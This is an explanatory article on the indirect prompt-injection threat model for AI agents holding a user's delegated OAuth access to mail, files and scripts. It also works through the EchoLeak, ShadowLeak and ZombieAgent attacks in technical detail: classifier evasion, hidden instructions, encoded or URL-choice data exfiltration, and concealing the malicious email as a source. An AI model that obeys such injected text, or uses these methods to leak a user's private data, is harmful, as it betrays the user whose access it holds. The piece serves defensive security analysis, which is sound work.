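# Prompt injection and AI agents that act with a user's delegated access to email, files and scripts: the threat model

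## What does a user hand over by connecting an AI agent to email and files?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that can take actions as well as write text. If a user asks it to find the plumber's invoice and put the due date in the calendar, it searches the mailbox, opens the message and creates the calendar entry. To do this it needs access to the user's accounts, which people usually give by clicking a button such as "Connect Gmail" and agreeing to a list of permissions. The agent can then act as the user, reading whatever the user can read and, if the permissions allow it, sending mail under the user's name and editing the user's files.

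The security problem is that the agent reads text other people wrote. Mailboxes and shared folders are full of it, and anyone who knows the user's email address can send more. Language models follow instructions in text, and they don't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those a stranger planted in a message or document. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the agent already has access. The possible damage depends first on the permissions the user granted when connecting the agent.

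### From "Connect Gmail" to the first API call

The agent connects through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow an application to act on their account without giving it the password. The exchange involves the user, the agent's provider (the company that runs the agent), the mail service, and Google's or Microsoft's authorization server, which issues the permissions. The agent reaches the mail service through an API, an interface that programs use instead of the web page a person would see.

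For an application that runs on a web server, Google's developer documentation sets out a sequence that goes roughly like this:

1. Before any user arrives, the provider registers its application with Google and obtains a client ID and a client secret, which identify the application later on.
2. The user presses "Connect Gmail". The provider's site redirects the browser to a Google address, and the request includes the scopes the provider wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail.
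3. Google signs the user in on its own page, so the provider never receives the password. A consent screen then lists the permissions and asks the user to agree.
4. If the user agrees, Google issues an authorization code. The provider's server exchanges the code for two strings, an access token and a refresh token.
5. The provider checks which scopes the user granted, since they may not match the ones it requested.
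6. The provider's software makes its first API call, perhaps for a list of recent messages, with the access token in the header of the request. Gmail accepts the token and returns the list.

The grant is the user's recorded consent, and a token is the string an application presents to prove that it holds a grant. Access tokens expire after a limited time, but a refresh token lets the application get new ones without asking the user again. Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications* explains that an authorized application can therefore use the API "after the user has left the application". Microsoft has a separate scope for this, `offline_access`, which it describes to users as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to".

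Closing the browser tab does not end the agent's access. Access normally continues until the user revokes it in the account settings or the refresh token stops working for another reason, which may seem fairly arbitrary to the user. For example, Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each application, and issuing another invalidates the oldest without warning.

The consent screen is the only point in the process where the user learns what the application will be able to do. Developers request scopes as web-address strings, and Google turns each string into a sentence for the user. The sentence isn't always what the developer's name for the scope would suggest. In Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons*, a scope that developers know as "Read current document" reaches the user as "View and manage documents that this application has been installed in", which covers managing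 documents as well as reading them.

Google also advises developers to ask for each scope only when the user first needs a feature that requires it. But agent providers have a reason to ask for a broad set of scopes at the start, because people want an agent to handle whatever they think of next.

### What the scopes permit

Here are some common scopes, with the companies' own descriptions. The Microsoft column gives the version that applies when an application acts for a signed-in user.

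| What the application can do | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | `gmail.readonly`: "View your email messages and settings" | `Mail.Read`: "read the signed-in user's mailbox" |
| Send mail | `gmail.send`: "Send email on your behalf" | `Mail.Send`: "Send mail as a user" |
| Read files | `drive.readonly`: "See and download all your Google Drive files" | `Files.Read.All`: "read all files the signed-in user can access" |
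| Edit files | `drive`: "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files" | `Files.ReadWrite.All`: "read, create, update, and delete all files the signed-in user can access" |
| Write scripts | `script.projects`: "Create and update Google Apps Script projects" | No counterpart here, since Apps Script is Google's own service |

These permissions divide access by type of operation and hardly at all by content. None of the Gmail scopes Google lists restricts an application to messages from known contacts or lets it send only to colleagues. A user who wants help with receipts therefore also gives the agent access to any medical correspondence in the mailbox.

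Some scopes also bundle operations. On the consent screen, a single line for `gmail.modify` covers reading, composing and sending. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an application create, update and delete messages, but sending also requires `Mail.Send`. This separation matters for prompt injection because an agent that reads email can take in an attacker's text, and sending email is one way it can leak private data. An assistant that answers email needs both permissions, so the separation helps only with applications whose providers don't request both.

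Narrower permissions exist for files. Google recommends `drive.file`, which covers only the files that the user uses with the application. That suits a tool for editing one document, but it's much less useful to an assistant that has to search all of Drive for something the user half remembers. Microsoft lists a preview permission that covers files the user selects and lasts several hours after the selection. Microsoft limits it to Office 365 file handlers, which are extensions that let OneDrive and SharePoint open particular types of file, and warns developers not to use it for calling the API directly.

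Google classes `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.modify` and the two Drive scopes in the table as restricted, the most sensitive of its three classes. Sending mail is one class lower. A provider that stores restricted Gmail data on its servers must go through a security assessment, but this covers the application and its operator, not the emails that strangers will later send to the user. The four Microsoft permissions in the table need no administrator's approval by default, though an organization can set a stricter policy.

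Programs written in Apps Script, Google's scripting service, can run with a user's permissions on mail, documents and spreadsheets. The scope in the table, which appears in Google's programming library, covers writing a script. Another scope, `drive.scripts`, covers changing what existing scripts do, and Google describes it as "Modify your Google Apps Script scripts' behavior". Neither scope gives general permission to run scripts. When an application runs a script through the API, Google requires a token that covers every scope the script uses, even those that the part being run doesn't need. When a person starts a script from inside a document, it runs as that person. In that case, Google scans the code to determine which scopes it needs, and asks for consent again if an edit adds a new service.

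### The user's access and an application's own

All of this is delegated access, in which the application acts as the user, within the user's own permissions. Applications can also have their own access, with no user present. The two kinds are easy to confuse because Microsoft uses some of the same names for both.

Microsoft uses a user called Tom to explain the difference between delegated and application permissions. An application with the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` on Tom's behalf can read any file in the organization that Tom can already read, whether he created it, someone shared it with him, or he has access through a team or group. It can do only what both the permission and Tom's own access allow. If the same application holds `Files.Read.All` as an application permission, it can read any file in the organization, regardless of Tom's access. Only an administrator with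 one of two senior roles can consent to the application permission.

Google's nearest equivalent is the service account, which belongs to the application rather than a person. The application proves its identity with a private key, and no consent screen appears.

Delegated access is the safer arrangement for an organization because an agent that goes wrong reaches one person's files rather than everybody's. This reassures Tom less, since the agent can still reach everything he can, which may be a great deal for someone who has spent ten years in shared folders. A valid token also doesn't establish that Tom wanted a particular action. If someone else's text caused the agent to open a file, the request carries the same token and scopes as if Tom had asked for it.

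### The agent's loop

The language model takes in text and produces text. It has no direct connection to Gmail, so a surrounding program, the host, turns some of the model's text into actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, describes a cycle in which the host gives the model definitions of the available tools, the model produces a structured call, and the host executes the call and returns the result, which may influence what the model does next.

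Suppose the user asks whether their landlord has replied. The host passes the question to the model along with a list of tools, such as one that searches mail and one that opens a message. The model outputs structured text that names the search tool and gives the landlord's name as the search term. The connector, the component that links the agent to Gmail, attaches the access token and sends the request. Gmail returns three matching messages. The host adds them to the text the model has already received and runs the model again. The model might then call the tool that opens the latest message, or it might answer the user, which ends the loop.

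In this arrangement, the token normally stays in the software around the model and never enters the model's input. Under Google's instructions, the provider's server stores the refresh token for later use. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the software that holds the credentials as potentially separate from the component that chooses the action. This is good design because an attacker who gets the model to print its entire input still doesn't get the token. But an attacker often doesn't need the token, because the connector will use it for any call the model produces.

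Each pairing of an agent with a service used to need a custom connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface that removes most of that work. Once somebody writes an MCP server for Outlook, the server publishes a list of tools with descriptions, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that take actions. They also cite research showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the machine that hosts them.

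MCP doesn't replace OAuth and can still use it for authorization. According to the vendor's documentation, Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* relies on Microsoft's ordinary delegated consent and stores tokens for the users who connect. Users can connect their mail and calendar without an administrator unless their organization has turned off user consent for applications. The company that operates the MCP server can be different from the one that makes the agent, so the user may be trusting one more party than the consent screen suggests.

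### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection began with people typing text that overrode a chatbot developer's instructions or made the chatbot reveal them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is an early full statement of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system is likely to read, and the system follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the victim's device or to the conversation.

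The paper demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications built for the study on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page worked even when they were invisible to a human reader. The demonstrations were qualitative and the models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds today.

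The paper's account of how attackers get instructions to a model has aged better. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page or in a code repository for a system to retrieve, or trick users into pasting them in. A short instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. An attacker can also email the instructions, which is a particular problem for a connected mailbox because the sender chooses the victim and the victim's own mail service delivers the message. Greshake and colleagues raised the possibility that a personal assistant could read an email containing instructions, look up personal data and send emails as instructed. They also saw that an email client with a built-in language model could spread the instructions to other people, like a computer worm.

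A language model can follow instructions in an email because it receives commands and content as a single sequence. The host builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the results of each tool call, and the model computes a continuation of the whole sequence. Ordinary software keeps commands and content apart. If a message contains the words "forward this to everyone", a conventional mail program only displays them, because it doesn't take commands from the text of messages.

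Developers label the source of each part of the model's input and train the model to give a user's request more weight than a sentence in a retrieved document. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the rest of the input, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. No separate mechanism inside the model stops it from acting on the text of an email. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, which security engineers work hard to prevent in other software.

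The usual harm from prompt injection in a chatbot without tools is a misleading answer, but a connected agent can respond to injected text with a tool call. The connector attaches the user's token to that call as it would to any other. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks it.

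## How does text in a document become an action in the user's name?

In the basic case, the attacker is an outsider with no access to the user's account, the agent or the company that runs it. They can put text where the agent will read it by sending an email or calendar invitation, sharing a file or publishing a web page. Surapani and colleagues also consider stronger adversaries, such as a dishonest tool supplier, an insider who hands out overly broad credentials, or someone who intercepts network traffic. These are far less common than outsiders with an email account.

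### What the attacker can and can't reach

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested a small agent against an attacker who only published web pages. The attacker could write a page's title, description, body and link text, and could send the agent through up to three redirects. The user always asked for a summary of the page. The attacker couldn't change that request, the agent's code or its tools, and couldn't read encrypted traffic or add messages to the conversation.

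The agent may read a page that the user never asked it to open. Many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation, and the preview can include a description that browsers don't display on the page. The attacker may not need to own the site, since a compromised advertising network or a reader's comment can carry the injected text.

A malicious email takes effect only when a request from the user leads the agent to open it, and the attacker controls neither the timing nor the wording of that request. The attacker can, however, make the email more likely to be opened. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a vulnerability Microsoft has since fixed, began with a single email. According to the software developer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the researchers filled the email with passages on subjects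 that employees were likely to ask about, so that Copilot would retrieve it when they asked an innocent question. An attacker can also test an email beforehand, because anyone can open an account with the same commercial agent.

The attacker can only add text to the model's input and hope that the output changes. The same text may work on one run and fail on the next. The attacker can't get the user's password or token, retrain the model, or edit the developer's standing instructions.

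Some researchers design defences for a worse case, in which the attacker dictates the model's entire output. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) makes this assumption and then asks what the surrounding software would still prevent. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents, but the assumption is sensible because nobody has to guess how persuasive the next attacker's text will be.

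*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers' goals into violations of confidentiality, such as copying private data, and violations of integrity, such as deleting data or redirecting money. Surapani and colleagues argue that an attack's severity depends on what the agent is authorized to do when the attack works, not on how sophisticated the text is. A crude instruction that reaches an agent able to edit all of Drive is worse than an ingenious one that reaches an agent able to read only a single document.

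### From an invoice to a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace a path from an email to an action the user never requested. Their example is constructed, not a recorded incident, but it uses ordinary components. The user's agent is an orchestrator, which divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. One of these handles finance. The steps below are theirs, with the checks a typical system would run at each one.

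1. The user asks the agent to summarize the invoices in their inbox. The main check took place earlier, when the user signed in and agreed to the scopes, and it passed because the mailbox is the user's own. The word "summarize" implies that the agent should only read, but this limit exists only in the user's sentence. Nobody has turned it into a rule that a mail service could enforce.
2. The agent opens a message that contains the attacker's text. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers reading mail, which it does. Some providers also run a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Microsoft had one on Copilot, and the EchoLeak researchers got past it with an email worded as if for a human reader.
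3. The attacker's text includes an instruction to do something else, such as forward data or start a payment. No access check runs here, because nothing has happened outside the model yet. The outcome depends on the model's training and on how the developer has labelled the text.
4. The orchestrator passes the instruction to the finance sub-agent. The software may verify that the request came from the orchestrator, and it did. The limit to reading doesn't travel with the request.
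5. The finance tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action. It can check that the credential covers payments, that the amount is a number and that the account number has the right format. Everything is in order.
6. The service at the end, perhaps a bank, authenticates the caller, and the caller is genuine. The service receives no record that a stranger's email led to the request.

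Each of these checks correctly verifies something about a credential, a sender or a format, but none compares the payment with what the user asked for. OAuth scopes don't help with that comparison because they don't record the user's task.

The attack can work without the sub-agent. If the user has granted `gmail.modify`, which covers both reading and sending, a single agent with one token can open the invoice and forward the mail. If the user has granted only `gmail.readonly`, Gmail will block sending and this simpler attack fails at the fifth step. Read-only access protects the user much less when there is a finance sub-agent, because the sub-agent has its own credential. An attacker's options therefore depend on the permissions of the agent and of everything it can pass work to.

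The user may not notice the attack. In the experiments by Lan and colleagues, the agent could send data out in the background and still return a harmless summary of the page, and checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. They used one small model and placed the sensitive data directly in its input, so the figure is better evidence that checking answers is a weak defense than of how larger agents behave. Logs don't necessarily help either. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their environments.

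### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The idea of a confused deputy is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there.

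The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote the debugging output on the user's authority and the statistics on its own, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and a list of forbidden files would have needed revision whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

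Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

Like the compiler, an email agent can do things that the author of the text it reads couldn't do alone. But the compiler's user ran the program and typed the file name in the place meant for file names. The email attacker never operates the agent, and the harmful request arrives as prose inside a document the agent has good reason to read. Surapani and colleagues point to two further differences: authority in an agent system is spread across users, operators, sub-agents and services, and the decision to act comes from a probabilistic model.

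The most serious difference is probably that a language model has no fixed record of the purpose of each action. The compiler's code determined whether each file it wrote contained statistics or debugging information, and the compiler lacked only a way to declare this. Suppose a developer gave an agent two tokens, one for carrying out the user's wishes and a much weaker one for anything that came from a stranger's text. The model would have to choose between them, and the stranger's text would influence the choice. Lan and colleagues make the related point that the older problem was uncertainty about whom the program was serving, whereas with an agent the uncertainty is about what the user intended.

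The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The news site The Record took this to mean that the traditional fixes for a confused deputy don't apply to language models. That is right about fixes that require the program to declare its purpose, but it seems too strong about capabilities, which can limit the damage whatever the model produces. An agent that holds only a reference to a folder of invoices can't make a payment. However, assistants don't generally work this way, and Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the literature they reviewed that applied the principle from end to end.

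### Why an access check doesn't detect the attack

Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that uses its own higher permissions to obtain something its user isn't allowed to have. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database but the agent does, and it answers. If R is the set of permitted accesses, the condition is:

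(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

A service can prevent this by checking the user's permissions instead of the agent's. Delegated access already does so, because the agent can reach only what the user can.

In the invoice example, the user is allowed to forward their own mail and to pay a bill. Both pairs are in R, so the condition fails and the attack isn't a confused deputy by this definition. An access check would allow both actions.

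The disagreement is about who corresponds to the compiler's user. Siu and colleagues say it is the agent's own user. If it is the attacker instead, the older description fits well, because the attacker couldn't forward the mail and the agent could. Dantuluri and Sundi use the term in this wider sense and summarize the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Most writing on prompt injection follows the wider usage.

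Siu and colleagues do have a place for the invoice attack in their framework. They consider an agent's action secure if it satisfies four properties:

- Task alignment means that the user's request is permissible and the agent's behaviour as a whole pursues it.
- Action alignment means that the individual action serves the request.
- Source authorization means that the agent takes instructions only from authenticated sources, such as the signed-in user.
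- Data isolation means that information goes only where the permissions allow.

Indirect prompt injection violates source authorization and action alignment together:

source ∉ S_auth and H_a(action, history, task) = 0

Here S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, and H_a equals 1 if the action serves the task and 0 otherwise. In the invoice example, the instruction came from a stranger, and forwarding mail doesn't help summarize invoices. Data isolation may also fail when private data leaves the account, but only if somebody has specified where the data may go.

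The definition requires both violations because users often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Someone who asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website expects it to use the oven temperature given there. A filter that blocked every outside instruction would prevent the agent from following the recipe.

To apply the test, a service would need to know which text caused the action, where that text came from and whether the action served the request. An ordinary API call to a mail service includes none of this information. The host can record where each piece of text came from, but identifying which piece caused a particular output requires tracing cause and effect inside a neural network. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem, and they present H_a as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, for example by asking another language model to judge.

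The definition is also difficult to apply when the attacker's text fits the task. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay any invoices that are due, and a message supplies false bank details. Making a payment serves the request, but a stranger chose the account. Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which text on a recipe site determines which of the user's payment methods a shopping agent uses. They call this a violation of source authorization even though the action serves the task. But under their combined formula, an unauthenticated source is acceptable whenever the action serves the task, so the same purchase counts as secure.

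One could fix this by describing actions more finely, so that paying the plumber and paying the plumber at a new account count as different actions. The fix then depends entirely on how well someone can judge H_a. Human clerks also fall for altered bank details, so this difficulty isn't unique to language models.

### The lethal trifecta

Users can't evaluate H_a, but they can check which tools they have connected, and the test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) needs only that information. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, warns that an attacker can use an agent to steal data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He advises users to avoid this combination altogether because nobody knows how to prevent the attack reliably. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, but he considers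 that a failing grade in web security.

A connected mailbox supplies the first two parts at once, because it holds both private correspondence and messages from strangers. The third, a way to send data out, is easy to add without noticing. Permission to send mail provides it, and so does permission to share a file with another address or to invite a guest to a calendar event with private text in its description. An agent that can do none of these may still load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, and the address itself can contain the stolen data.

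One tool can provide all three parts. Willison describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read private repositories as well as public issues, which an attacker can write. It could also create pull requests, or proposed changes to code, through which the private data could leak. He observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all flaws of this kind in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak. They can't do the same for a user who combines tools from several suppliers, which MCP makes easy.

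The trifecta works well as a test for data theft, which is all that Willison claims for it. It doesn't cover attacks on integrity, which need only untrusted text and permission to change something, as the combinations in the table below show. The table assumes that the agent reads a private mailbox and can communicate externally only in the ways listed.

| What else the agent can do | All three parts present? | What injected text could cause |
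|---|---|---|
| Answer the user in plain text | No | A false answer, such as the wrong bank details in a summary |
| Load images from web addresses | Yes | Theft of mail |
| Delete mail but not send it | No | Loss of messages |
| Send mail | Yes | Theft of mail, or fraud in the user's name |

An agent with Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` permission but not `Mail.Send` has the combination in the third row. If it has no other way to send data out, it passes the trifecta test, but it can still delete every message from the user's solicitor.

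Fraud also needs less than the table may suggest, because it uses an outgoing channel but doesn't have to reveal anything private. If the agent emails the user's accountant to request a transfer, the message may contain no secrets, and the accountant will probably believe it because it really came from the user's account.

### Misusing a token and stealing one

In all of these attacks, the token stays with the connector and the attacker works through the agent. Token theft is a separate attack, because someone who has copied a token can call the mail service directly, without the agent or persuasive text.

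Dantuluri and Sundi treat the two as separate threats, along with compromised sub-agents and injections that lead an agent to acquire or use more permissions than its task requires. They derive eight security requirements and state which threats each one addresses. Three of them apply to token theft but not to the confused deputy:

- binding a token to the software that received it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere
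- giving tokens short lifetimes
- replacing keys and secrets regularly.

Three others apply to the confused deputy but not to token theft:

- tracing each delegation back to a human's grant
- ensuring that authority can only narrow as one agent passes it to another
- revoking authority promptly.

Only the remaining two, a tamper-evident audit record and enforcement outside the model, apply to both. This division is slightly oversimplified, since revocation is also the obvious response to a stolen token.

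Token binding shows why prompt injection and token theft are worth treating as separate threats. If injected text leads an agent to forward mail, the connector presents the right token from the right software, so the binding check passes. Conversely, a model that ignored all injected text would not stop a thief who had copied tokens from the provider's database.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their own authorization software blocked both threats. They tested it with scripted attacks, without a live model. The software guarantees that an agent can't exceed its delegated authority. That would stop the invoice agent from making a payment if its delegation covered only reading. It helps much less with an assistant whose job is to answer email, because the assistant is already authorized to send email.

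An attacker who misuses an agent's access to a mailbox can also steal credentials from it. One of Willison's examples is an injected request to forward password-reset emails to the attacker, who could use them to take over other accounts. Keeping the token in the connector protects that token, but not passwords or keys that people have emailed to themselves.

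## How have connected mailboxes and calendars been made to leak?

In 2025 and 2026, security firms found ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini leak private mail and calendar entries. The five main demonstrations came from Aim Security, Radware, Miggo and Varonis, all of which sell security products. The assistants' makers had fixed the flaws by the time the firms published their findings, so the attacks no longer work as described.

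None of the five needed permission to send mail. In four of them, the data left through requests for web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address of every page or image requested from it, and commonly logs it, so the attacker can read the data there. Security researchers call it exfiltration when data is moved, by this or any other method, out of an account to a place the attacker can read.

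### EchoLeak: an email to a Copilot user

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching what they can already read, including their mailbox, stored files and Teams chats. An outsider can't use a company's Copilot but can email its employees. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built an attack that used this and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the head of the lab (Ravia, 2025).

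Zero-click means the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent. The victim still has to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email. The lab didn't know in detail how Copilot's search worked, but search systems of this kind often represent each piece of text as a point in a mathematical space, with similar subjects close together, and retrieve the text nearest the question. A short email sits at one point and comes up for few questions, so the researchers filled theirs with passages on different workplace subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

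The email, which never mentioned AI, got past Microsoft's injection classifier. Another safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting notation that Copilot uses. At this point the researchers had an attack that needed one click. The employee had to follow a link in Copilot's answer that had private data in its address.

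They removed the need for a click by using an image, which browsers load automatically. The less common notation worked for images too. However, Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images from. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the image.

The list included many of Microsoft's own services, some of which fetch outside addresses on request. A SharePoint service did so only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, but a Teams service that generates previews required no invitation. The browser asked Teams for the image, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address with the private data in it. The email had also told Copilot not to mention the email as a source, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

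In this attack, Copilot only wrote text. It couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study that relies on public information and didn't reproduce the attack. The data leaked because the employee's browser displayed Copilot's answer and tried to load the image in it. If the page had shown the answer as plain text, the same injection would have produced a strange answer but no automatic leak.

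The content security policy was harder to bypass than the classifier and the link filter. Those two looked for familiar patterns, and the researchers got past them by rewording and reformatting. The browser enforces the policy however persuasive an email is, and the researchers got around it only after what Ravia calls "tedious digging" turned up an exception.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's input: the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mail and files, and details such as the organization's name. In the email, the attacker asked for the most sensitive item and left the model to choose it, so they didn't need to know what was in the mailbox.

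Microsoft began to fix the problem in April 2025 and deployed a full fix on its servers in May. Public disclosure followed on 11 June, under the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Aim rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that the flaw hadn't affected any of them.

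Aim has published conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the lab knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the company's question-and-answer page, says that organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. This may be because the setting arrived with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options of this kind. The setting also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer find external messages such as a plumber's invoice.

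Aim also calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI product, though that depends on what counts as one. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. He reported the same problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which responded that May with a content security policy. Ravia argues that EchoLeak is new because earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could take only limited kinds of data. That distinction seems fair, but the idea of leaking data through an image was at least two years old by the time of EchoLeak.

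### ShadowLeak: ChatGPT researching a Gmail inbox

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it search the web at the same time. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on this setup. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability by the time Radware published the attack in September 2025.

In Radware's test, the inbox contained two relevant emails. One was a genuine message from a human resources department with an employee's name and home address, and the other was from the attacker and appeared to be about a company restructuring. An attacker can make the instructions in such an email invisible to a human reader, for example by using white text on a white background. The user then asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source that might have information about their process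 for new employees. Deep Research read both messages, put the employee's name and home address into a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it.

The user's request helped the attacker because the user asked about the subject that the attacker's email was supposedly about, and told the agent to check every source. The attack might well have gone differently if the user had asked for one particular message, but Radware doesn't report testing that.

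The attack took several attempts to develop. An email that told the agent to send personal details to an outside address failed, and so did one that claimed the user had asked for this. The agent also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it.

Radware's researchers then learned which tool opened web pages by asking the agent about its tools and reading the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. When they named that tool in the email, some requests got through. More got through when they also told the agent to keep trying after failures, but it sometimes left out the personal details. The agent wouldn't put readable personal information into the web address.

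The version that worked persuaded the agent to encode the details first, supposedly to keep them secure. Radware believes the model encoded them before passing the request to the software that makes web requests, which therefore received only a string that looked meaningless. Radware is inferring from the outside how OpenAI's systems fit together, but its explanation matches the sequence of failures. It also suggests that persuading the model was easier than getting past the restrictions on the browsing tool.

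Radware reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" for the final version but doesn't say how many tests it ran. A perfect score in five tests would be much weaker evidence than one in 500. OpenAI's later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email that matches Radware's, along with the same user request, but reports a 50% success rate. OpenAI attributes the email to external researchers without naming them in the text.

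The two figures may describe different tests. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version of the attack the day after its first report, and describes the email it published as one of several that worked. Each company also has a reason to prefer its own number. The discrepancy makes little practical difference to the mailbox's owner, because an attack that takes one email and works half the time is already a serious problem.

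Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on 3 September.

Radware tested only Gmail but argues that the same method would work through any connector, for example with a Google Drive document, a calendar invitation or a Teams message. This is plausible because the agent reads all of these as text, but each service may have its own filters.

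### Leaks through the display and leaks from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak, the first request came from the employee's browser, while in ShadowLeak it came from OpenAI's servers, because Deep Research runs and opens web pages there. Radware calls these client-side and service-side leaks.

Companies that guard against data theft usually watch the connection between their employees and the internet. They may inspect web traffic at a gateway, install monitoring software on laptops, or set rules for browsers. None of this detects a leak like ShadowLeak, because the mail goes from Google to OpenAI and the stolen details go from OpenAI to the attacker. The employee's laptop only sends a question to ChatGPT and receives a report, as the company expects.

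Google's records wouldn't help much either, because they would presumably show an authorized application reading mail, as the user had asked. Only OpenAI could see both the mailbox contents and the request to the attacker's server, so the company whose mail was at risk depended on OpenAI to notice the leak.

Deep Research opened the attacker's address in the background, so the user also had less to notice than with a leak through the display, which may leave a broken image in the answer. The attacker had more choice of destination too. ChatGPT restricted which sites it would display images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open.

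However, Radware overstates the contrast. The browser in EchoLeak contacted Teams, and a Microsoft server could then contact the attacker. A company monitoring its own network would have seen only an employee's browser requesting something from Microsoft, which happens all day in an office that uses Microsoft 365. The main advantage of a display leak for the defender is probably that a strict browser policy can block the image, whereas no browser setting affects what OpenAI's servers do.

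### ZombieAgent: data in the choice of address

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it appeared in an email but couldn't add anything to it, even if the email told it to. This seems to solve the problem completely, because an address the attacker wrote before the theft can't contain the stolen data.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the firm got around this restriction. The attacker supplies a set of fixed web addresses and assigns a meaning to each. ChatGPT opens them unaltered, and its choice of address conveys the data to the attacker.

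Information theory measures how much each choice conveys. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Radware's set covered 26 letters, ten digits and a space, which makes 37 options:

log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits

A sequence of n choices can distinguish 37ⁿ messages. Four choices would be enough in principle for a six-digit security code, which has a million possible values, because 37⁴ is about 1.87 million. A name and address would take more choices, but the same method works.

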